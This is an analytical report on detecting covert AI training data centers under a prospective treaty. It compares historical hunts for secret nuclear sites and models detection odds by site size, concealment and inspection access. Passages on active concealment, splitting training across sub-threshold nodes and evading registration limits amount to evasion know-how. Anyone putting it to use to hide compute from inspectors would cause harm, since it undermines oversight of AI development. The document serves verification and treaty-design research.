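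The reference site would also be a small source of carbon dioxide. Gas turbines supplying 200 MW all year would emit about a million tonnes, around a tenth as much as a large coal plant. An error of a few percent in the emissions figure for one such coal plant would equal a third or more of the site's emissions.

Heat and water vapor can show whether a known plant is running. The infrared channels on VIIRS detect flares and steel furnaces at night because they are so hot, and a white plume above a cooling tower means the plant is releasing heat. An analyst could use a year of images to estimate how often a power station ran and compare this with its reported output. False reports are easiest to catch when a plant that is officially closed is running. A plant that delivers 800 MW to the grid when its reported output is 1,000 MW would look much the same as one that delivers the full 1,000 MW.

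These checks are too coarse to replace the official figures in the residual method, which requires knowing a country's electricity generation to within about 1%. VIIRS also cannot detect a data center's equipment as it detects a furnace, because the equipment is much cooler. A closed state that burned fuel in an undeclared plant would run a greater risk of exposure, because an analyst could question the plant's purpose without measuring its output accurately.

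## How hidden nuclear sites such as Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were found

There is no public case of outsiders finding an undeclared AI data center, so nobody knows from experience how well satellite images, electricity figures and delivery records would reveal one. The closest precedent is the decades-long search by foreign governments for secret nuclear sites, which states have built underground and behind false walls.

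A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Modern plants spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Older ones used gaseous diffusion, which pumps the gas through porous barriers and takes roughly 50 times as much electricity. Plutonium forms in a reactor, and a separate plant extracts it from the used fuel. Most states have promised to declare such plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check them.

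### Natanz

Iran built its main enrichment plant near Natanz, about 150 km north of Isfahan. Excavation was probably under way by 2001. The public learned of the site on August 14, 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. Its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) names Natanz and a second site at Arak. The group gave only a rough location for Natanz and mistook it for a plant that made nuclear fuel.

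David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, used the group's directions to search a satellite company's archive. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) describes an image from September 16, 2002, that shows a security fence, heavy trucks moving earth and two unfinished underground halls, each about 190 by 170 meters. The halls had a combined area of about 60,000 square meters and could hold about 50,000 centrifuges, at roughly one square meter per machine.

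The image of Natanz did not by itself show that the halls were for centrifuges. When Albright and Hinderstein published the first pictures in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (December 2002), they relied on "confidential sources" as well as their own assessment. On *The Iran Breakdown* (2025), a podcast from the American think tank FDD, Albright recalled that they could quickly find the heavy-water plant at Arak. Such a plant has tall steel columns, which are easier to recognize from above than a buried hall.

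IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei asked Iran about both sites in September 2002. Iran agreed to an October visit, but it did not take place until February 21–22, 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) reports that Iran first declared the Natanz plants during the visit. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the inspectors saw about 160 centrifuges and components for another 1,000.

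Iran had not clearly broken the rules by keeping the large halls secret. Until February 26, 2003, it had to describe a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. After the visit, Iran accepted a stricter rule requiring it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. The violations the IAEA listed that June concerned uranium imported in 1991 and the places where Iran had stored and processed it.

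American intelligence probably knew about Natanz before the exile group spoke about it publicly. Jeffrey Lewis's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) cites a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based partly on reconnaissance images and purchasing records, and that the IAEA had received the exact coordinates about six months earlier. Lewis adds that, according to a book by Ron Suskind, the United States had recruited a member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran's centrifuge technology in the 1990s.

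Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, places the exile group's press conference a few weeks after the American briefing. He believes someone leaked the information to the group but offers no direct proof. ElBaradei (2003), in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, said the information reached the IAEA in September 2002, although Lewis notes that ElBaradei had earlier confirmed the mid-2002 date to a reporter. American officials had an interest in denying that Natanz had surprised them, but Hibbs's article appeared little more than four months after the press conference and gave specific details, so it seems the more reliable account.

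### Fordow

Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2003 that Iran could build a small centrifuge plant that would be extremely difficult to detect. Iran later built one at Fordow, inside a mountain about 20 km north of Qom. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* reports the American finding that the tunnels lie on a Revolutionary Guard base. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), the plant was to hold 3,000 centrifuges, enough for about one bomb a year.

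On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a new enrichment plant. UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog seeking access to new Iranian fuel enrichment plant* (2009) quotes Iran's promise to provide more information in "an appropriate and due time". The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the site on September 25. Western diplomats told Reuters (2009) that Iran had written only after learning that the three countries' intelligence services had discovered the plant.

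American officials said at the time that they had been watching the site for several years. The governments have not disclosed what first led them to it. They had reasons to delay the announcement, since going public earlier could have exposed their sources and prompted Iran to move the project.

The date when construction began at Fordow is disputed. Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen the site in the second half of 2007. Commercial satellite images that the IAEA obtained showed work on the tunnel entrances from 2002 to 2004, and again from 2006. Brannan (2009), in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, used other images to date the start of the enrichment plant to between January 2006 and June 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security, where Brannan worked, thought the earlier tunnels probably belonged to the military. But in its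 later *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, the institute noted that the plant's much larger entrances are in the same place as the earlier ones, and asked Iran for documents that would settle the question.

Satellites had photographed the tunnel entrances in June 2004 and March 2005, and both images were on Google Earth by 2009. An outside analyst would have had trouble recognizing a nuclear site because the entrances looked like those of other military tunnels. Brannan told Inter Press Service that Iran's military had "hundreds of these around Iran". A search for one data center among 100,000 industrial buildings would face the same base-rate problem.

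Inspectors confirmed the site soon after its location became public. The IAEA (2009) reports that Iran agreed on October 4 to give access and that inspectors examined the plant on October 26 and 27. They found construction well advanced, and Iran said the plant would start up in 2011.

### Al Kibar

Syria went further in disguising its site at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the country's eastern desert. American intelligence officials told reporters on April 24, 2008, that Syria had begun building a plutonium-producing reactor there in 2001 with North Korean help, and that it closely resembled the reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center. Syria had covered the building with thin outer walls and a second roof, which made it look like a plain box from above. The reactor also had no cooling tower, because pumps were to bring water from the river through underground pipes.

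The United States had known for years of contacts between Syrians and North Korean nuclear specialists. In 2005 it received indications of a joint project in the region, but did not learn where it was. Analysts searched satellite images and found a large building that they could not identify. In spring 2007 U.S. officials obtained photographs taken inside the building during construction, which showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and the openings for fuel and control rods. According to press accounts, Israeli agents had copied the photographs from a Syrian official's computer.

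Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007. Syria soon cleared the wreckage and put up a new building in its place. At the briefing the following April, the American officials said they had high confidence that the target had been a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. They had found no plant for extracting the plutonium.

IAEA inspectors visited Al Kibar in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria had kept the building out of public view for six years, and inspectors took almost four more to reach a formal finding.

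### A magazine photograph from the Urals

Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar all came to light before they began operating, so electricity use did not expose them. Electricity use was a much more useful clue to the Soviet Union's nuclear plants. The Soviet government began building secret nuclear cities deep in the forest in 1946 and 1947 and, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, left them off the maps.

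In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, agency officer Henry Lowenhaupt recalls proposing that a bomber take off from Iran, photograph the plants in the Urals and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The State Department refused in December 1949.

Lowenhaupt recounts in *The Decryption of a Picture* that in August 1958 his CIA colleague Charles Reeves, who had run the power network around Boston, showed him a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room of the Urals power grid, with a large wall diagram of the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture had been cropped.

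Reeves recognized one station because its line connections matched a diagram of the Kama hydroelectric plant in a Soviet trade journal. Other publications described two lines running from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk, so he could identify that substation and then its neighbors. He checked his guesses by counting generator symbols. The panels he took for two other stations had eight and five, the same numbers of generators a British delegation had seen there in 1957.

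The nuclear sites appeared on the diagram as large substations with no city nearby to explain them. A Soviet book helped Reeves identify which lines supplied one of them. It listed a line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles long, but measuring that distance along the railroad led him to Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a gaseous diffusion plant. Photographs from spy balloons confirmed the routes of other lines. In total he used 103 Soviet publications, four delegation reports, interviews with 11 returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

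In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, and that the plutonium complex at Kyshtym received 150 MW, give or take 30%. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk, and analysts concluded that his figure for the plant was about 10% too high. This was a strong result, although the check also relied on photographs rather than a meter. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so analysts could not check that estimate.

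Reeves measured sites that the CIA already knew or suspected. CIA economists were trying the residual method on the region's electricity, and managers doubted that either approach would give reliable figures. The National Photographic Interpretation Center (1961) also examined photographs of an area south of Sverdlovsk for new industries that might explain the power supply there.

### A false alarm at Kumchang-ri

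A mistaken suspicion can be expensive to settle. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or plutonium plant in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. FAS's *Kumchangni* lists the grounds for suspicion reported in South Korea, including a guarded, isolated location, high-voltage wiring, a dam that could store cooling water and 400,000 cubic meters of excavation. A South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site could be operating by 2002 or 2003.

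North Korea said the tunnels were for storing food and demanded $300 million for access. It eventually received 600,000 tons of food aid instead, worth about the same amount, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May 1999. They measured and filmed the tunnels and found mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the official statement reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Aboveground, they found unfinished dams and a substation. The United States concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor of the Yongbyon type and poorly designed for extracting plutonium. The complex was still empty on a second visit, according to the State Department (2000).

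The visits established what was in the tunnels, but not why North Korea had dug them. FAS notes that a nuclear plant could still go there after substantial changes. Each clue had an innocent explanation, and even together the clues were not enough to identify the site. The reference site would need an excavation of about the same size if it were underground, so a hall for 100,000 H100s could raise the same suspicion and be just as hard to identify from outside.

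Another suspected site lies only a kilometer from the tunnels. Officials in North Asia told Albright's institute that North Korea had tested explosives for nuclear weapons at Kumchang-ri, but did not say exactly where. In *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, Albright and Faragasso (2026) describe searching Google Earth and finding a bunker beside what look like blast craters. The bunker had been visible in images since at least 2010, and another group had labeled it a missile launch site. It seems plausible that it is a test site, but the analysts were looking for one, and no one has inspected the bunker.

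### Whether human sources come first

It may be too simple to say that human sources find secret sites and satellite images confirm them. The table compares the cases and adds a recent one from Yongbyon.

| Site | Work began | First known clue | What settled the question | Time from start to exposure | Physical traces that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | About 2001 | Spy satellite images and purchasing records; in public, the exile group | Inspectors' visit in 2003 | 1–2 years | Two large pits, earth-moving |
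| Fordow | 2006 (tunnels from 2002) | Not published | Iran's letter and an inspection in 2009 | About 3 years (7 from the first tunnels) | Tunnel entrances |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | Syrian contacts with North Korea | Photographs from inside, then uranium particles | 6 years to the strike | A large isolated building, river pumps |
| Urals diffusion plant | 1946–47 | Not clear | U-2 photographs in 1959 | About 12 years to the photographs | Power lines and substations |
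| Kumchang-ri | Not clear | Excavation, wiring and a dam | Visit in 1999, which found empty tunnels | No nuclear plant found | Volume of excavation |
| New hall at Yongbyon | Probably late 2024 | Satellite images | North Korea's own pictures | About half a year | Shape and layout of the building |

At Natanz, the first public evidence clearly came from human sources, but earlier American suspicions seem to have rested largely on images and purchasing records. At Al Kibar, intelligence about people pointed to the region, and images then showed the exact site. At Yongbyon, images came first. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) judged a new building to be a likely enrichment plant because it resembled the suspected one at Kangson. North Korea later publicized a visit by Kim Jong Un to an enrichment hall, and Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* reports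 that the hall fits the suspected site and appears to hold about 9,184 centrifuges. However, analysts were already watching Yongbyon closely, so a new building there was much easier to notice than one at an unknown location.

The table includes only secret plants that have been exposed, so the delays of one to 12 years are probably shorter than the true average, and the table can't show what share of secret sites escapes detection. Governments also keep some first clues private, as they did with Fordow, so any count of how many sites were found through human sources and how many through images is unreliable.

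### Where a data center differs

Nuclear inspectors can look for particles that remain after the equipment is gone. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (August 2003) reports that inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles at Natanz that did not match Iran's declarations. Inspectors also found that Iran had considerably modified a workshop in Tehran before letting them take samples, which could have made the results less accurate. Chips leave no such residue, so inspectors who reached an emptied data center would find only its power and cooling equipment.

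A data center uses far more electricity than a centrifuge plant, however. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the finished halls at Natanz could do up to 250,000 separative work units of enrichment a year. At a rough 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, the average load would be:

250,000 × 100 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 2,900 kW, or 2.9 MW

The reference site's 200 MW is about 70 times as much as Natanz draws, and the version with Rubin chips would still draw 17 to 20 times as much. On the same assumptions, Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges would need less than 0.2 MW, too little for almost any search of electricity records or thermal images to detect. The reference site's power demand is closer to that of the Urals diffusion plant, which drew roughly 900 MW and needed the lines and substations that Reeves identified from the control room wall.

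## How large a site could stay hidden, and for how long

Governments usually needed more than one kind of evidence to expose a secret nuclear site. Searchers looking for an undeclared data center could draw on at least five: satellite images, flights over the site, electricity records, purchases of chips and heavy equipment, and human sources. Suppose that each has a 30% chance of exposing a particular site in a year. Nobody has measured these chances, so the numbers are only an illustration. If the five are independent, the site escapes them all for a year with a probability of 0.7⁵, or 17%:

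chance of detection within one year = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

chance of detection within two years = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Five mediocre detection methods combine into a strong one only if they fail for unrelated reasons, and often they don't. A state that closes its airspace probably also controls the utility and can punish whistleblowers. An owner who hides the cooling equipment is likely to be careful about purchases too.

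Suppose instead that half of all owners are careful and cut each method's chance of detecting their site to 5% a year, while the other half are careless and face 55%. The average is still 30%, but the combined chance of detection is much lower.

| Chance of detection within | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent methods at 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Half the owners careful, half careless | 60% | 70% | 86% |
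| Careful owners only | 23% | 40% | 72% |

In the second row, about 98% of the sites that stay hidden through the first year belong to careful owners, so another year of the same search adds little. A careful owner has a 50% chance of staying hidden for about 2.7 years.

A careful owner who spent two years building a site and three months training a model there would have about a 44% chance of being detected. The training run alone would carry only about a 6% chance.

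### Detection by size

Each method's chance of detecting a site depends heavily on the site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten consider four sizes, first with no effort to hide the site and then with active concealment, where the owner suppresses or disguises the site's signatures. The table summarizes their judgments. Its last two columns show how long each site would take, with its chips running at their theoretical peak, to reach the lowest and highest of the four training caps mentioned earlier.

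| H100-equivalents | Without concealment | With active concealment | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Can't be ruled out, but hard to hide | 1.4 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Can't be ruled out | 14 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Much harder to detect | Harder still | 6 days | 16 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | Harder still | 58 days | 160 years |

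Below 10,000 H100-equivalents, the smaller a site is, the weaker its signatures and the more places resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers of at least 1 MW worldwide, and 1 MW is roughly the size of a 1,000-chip site. Millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States each draw about as much power as a 100-chip site.

The 10,000 figure rests only on Clymer's classifier test, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also call active concealment under-investigated, so the third column, which matters most for an undeclared site, is the weakest part of the table.

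A search could not enforce some of the proposed limits. In a comparison of eight proposals, two limit a cluster's speed. One would ban clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second and require a license above 10¹⁸, and the other sets these limits at 10¹⁹ and 10¹⁷. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the bans start at about 100,000 and 10,000 H100s, and the license requirements at about 1,000 and 100. Searchers could probably find an openly built site that broke either ban, but they would have little hope of finding one that merely lacked a license.

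The 10,000 threshold will also rise, because the classifier's limit depended on a site's size and power, about 10 MW. Assuming Epoch AI's overheads, a site drawing 10 MW in total can run about 5,000 H100s, or Rubin chips equivalent to 17,500 to 20,400 H100s. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, 10 MW would support 65,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents in 2030, not far below the reference site. A covert owner might not get the newest chips, but inspectors could not count on that.

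### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate what a cheater could hide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into data centers that both can inspect. Because neither trusts the other, the AI Futures Project had to estimate how many chips one side could hide.

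Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives the scenario team's estimate that 1.5% of chips would stay hidden. Inspectors would find the rest because most chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the others. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that states could declare. This similar figure comes from the same team, so it doesn't confirm the first estimate.

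The analysis divides detection into two stages, the first being the period when a state diverts the chips. It assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its own part competently. Under these assumptions, it estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

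In the second stage, the project has to operate for years without being exposed, and the median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents does not yet account for that risk. In the scenario with a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or five reference sites. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. A hidden share of 1.5% would be 3 million, twice the median, so the 98.5% figure appears to be near the pessimistic end of the estimated range.

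A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could break a treaty quickly, since at peak speed it would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days. In the analysis described by Astral Codex Ten, the greater concern is whether the project could overtake everyone else. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, 200 times as much as the covert project has, and the analysis treats computing capacity as a main driver of progress. By its calculation, the cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

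Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they say more work could improve the analysis significantly. In the story, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of reliable lie detectors and AI monitoring that protects private data. Without these inventions, the team members still think someone would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but they are less sure.

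The 98.5% figure is a demanding assumption by present standards. Outside researchers have traced only about 78% of AI computing capacity to its owners, though governments with access to sales records could do much better. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equals about 3% of the total capacity in that count. If the total grew to 200 million H100-equivalents, the chips already smuggled would shrink to about 0.3% of it, but that helps only if smugglers don't keep taking a similar share of new chips.

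### Thousands of sites with 16 chips each

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a much stricter agreement. Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers and draw about 30 kW with cooling, as much as 25 to 30 American homes. Satellites could not find a cluster that small, so MIRI's argument that inspectors would catch a large covert project depends on finding the chips and the people.

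Under the proposal, inspectors would audit suppliers to locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. One member of MIRI's team guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would still be missed, but admits that nobody knows. The table compares this with the other estimates.

| Estimate | Hidden or untraced H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten: chips still untraced after further work, 2026 | About 1 million |
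| AI Futures Project: chips diverted before an agreement, median | 1.5 million |
| AI Futures Project: the covert project in the scenario | 500,000 |
| MIRI team member: chips missed under its agreement | 10,000–500,000 |

All four are judgments about different moments, so their rough agreement is weak evidence. But none of them rules out a reference site.

The hidden stock should shrink because chips fail and the owner could not easily replace them, but the rate is unclear. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use, while the MIRI researcher knew of no good estimate. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, 500,000 chips would fall to about 164,000 after five years and 54,000 after ten.

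An owner could also try to stay under the registration limit by spreading the chips over many places. In such distributed training, small groups of machines, called nodes, exchange results over ordinary network connections. MIRI's draft already treated machines that work together as a single cluster, however far apart they are. But this rule was hard to enforce, because the owner of a node with fewer than 16 H100s could deny that it belonged to a larger cluster.

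MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this loophole with a simulator that predicts how well such a network would train a model. The results led MIRI to add a second limit on unregistered nodes, 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, which is the amount in 16 H100s. The old rule let owners fit more memory in a node by using slower chips. A node could hold 48 chips with a third of an H100's speed and the same memory, but the new rule allows only 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model this way and requires five times as many nodes.

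A network of 500,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 31,250 such nodes, and technicians would have to set up and maintain every one. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that none of the technicians talked. If 600 technicians each had a 0.1% chance a year of reporting the network, there would be a 45% chance that at least one did so within a year. At 1% each, it would be 99.8%. The result depends almost entirely on the guessed reporting rate, and on whether the technicians knew what they were maintaining.

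Inspections would also work better against a dispersed network than against a single site. If the 31,250 nodes were scattered among a million ordinary business premises, one random inspection would have a 3% chance of hitting a node, and 100 inspections would have about a 96% chance of hitting at least one. MIRI argues that evidence at one node might expose the whole operation, though it concedes that the owner could disguise the network traffic.

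MIRI concludes that such a network is highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems plausible for tens of thousands of nodes, but less plausible for 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each. Those sites would be far above the registration limit, but inspectors would have to find them first, and each would need far less power than the reference site.

A training run split across 20 sites has to send some of its traffic between them, which creates a signature that a single building lacks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the distinctive traffic of a training run normally stays on the cluster's internal network, where outsiders can't observe it. Training methods that exchange data rarely would weaken the traffic signature, just as they weaken the shared rhythm in the sites' electricity use.

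### Better algorithms and untested plans

Every estimate of how large a site could stay hidden depends on an assumption about how large a site needs to be, and better algorithms reduce that size by reducing the computation needed for a given capability. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a job that now needs 100,000 H100s would need 10,000, which moves the site down a row in the table of detection by size. Astral Codex Ten warns that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, an agreement between states that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

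In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, governments restrict research on algorithms and let AI improve mostly through more computing capacity, because a covert project can copy published ideas but not chips. A commenter objected that the scenario does too little to stop researchers from finding and publishing a far more efficient learning algorithm. The authors replied that the plan includes significant restrictions, but they also want research to be public, so a covert project would learn of any advance without doing the research itself.

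Limits on chips would not stop research. MIRI cites early work finding that about two thirds of the recent AI innovations studied used less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so it wants to monitor researchers too. A member of its team guesses that removing the 500 most important people from the field would slow progress in algorithms to about a third of its present rate. If so, inspectors could learn something about a covert project, whatever the size of its buildings, from which researchers had stopped working publicly.

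The danger from a hidden site also depends on what the rest of the world is doing. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author argued that 100,000 hidden GPUs would bring little strategic advantage while the rest of the world had vastly more. But if governments had dismantled the chip industry and paused AI for decades, he thought the same project might be a few years from superintelligence by 2040. His opponent thought it would have run out of working chips and put the chance that spies would uncover it at over 70%, though neither could point to a comparable case.

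These proposals are all untested. MIRI's simulator extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has built, and it does not estimate how often people keep secrets. No state has tried to hide a cluster from inspectors who published their results. A realistic trial would be fairly easy to arrange. A government could secretly install a few thousand chips in one of its own buildings and pay an independent team to look for them.

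### The cost of a false accusation

Searchers will sometimes accuse the wrong state. The false alarm at Kumchang-ri led the United States to give North Korea 600,000 tons of food aid. A mistake under an AI treaty could do much more harm, because MIRI's proposal allows enforcement to escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. A mistaken attack could kill people and provoke retaliation, and would make the next accusation harder to believe. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how to respond to a detected violation.

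Accusers can protect themselves by waiting for a second kind of evidence, but this takes time. In the illustration with five independent methods at 30%, suppose each method also has a 2% chance a year of raising a false alarm about an innocent state.

| Rule for making an accusation | Real site accused within 1 year | Real site accused within 2 years | Innocent state accused within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
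| One method is enough | 83% | 97% | 18% |
| Two methods must agree | 47% | 82% | 1.4% |

Requiring a second method to detect a site before accusing its owner removes more than nine tenths of false accusations and delays exposure by about a year. It also makes a carefully hidden site much less likely to be exposed. If each method has a 5% chance per year of detecting the site, the chance that at least one does so within two years is 40%, but the chance that at least two do is only 8%.

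### What access changes

A closed state can keep searchers out of its airspace and electricity records. In the illustration, losing those two methods reduces the chance of detection within a year from 83% to 66%, and within two years from 97% to 88%. The real reduction could be greater, because searchers use flights and meter readings to tell a running site from an empty shell.

Inspections ease the dilemma over false alarms. If a treaty lets inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, one piece of evidence is enough to justify a visit, and a false alarm disrupts the host for a few days and perhaps exposes some commercial or military secrets. The inspectors need a second method only if the host refuses the visit.

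Random inspections would help most against careful owners, because inspectors inside a building could see cooling equipment that a roof hides from above. If inspectors visited 100 sites at random each year from a list of 1,000 that included the hidden site, they would have a 10% chance of visiting it in any year. That is about twice the chance of finding a careful owner's site with any one remote method. Over five years, the chance from the visits alone would be 41%. MIRI's agreement would give the United States and China the right to make such inspections, but Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not modeled how the two countries would check each other.
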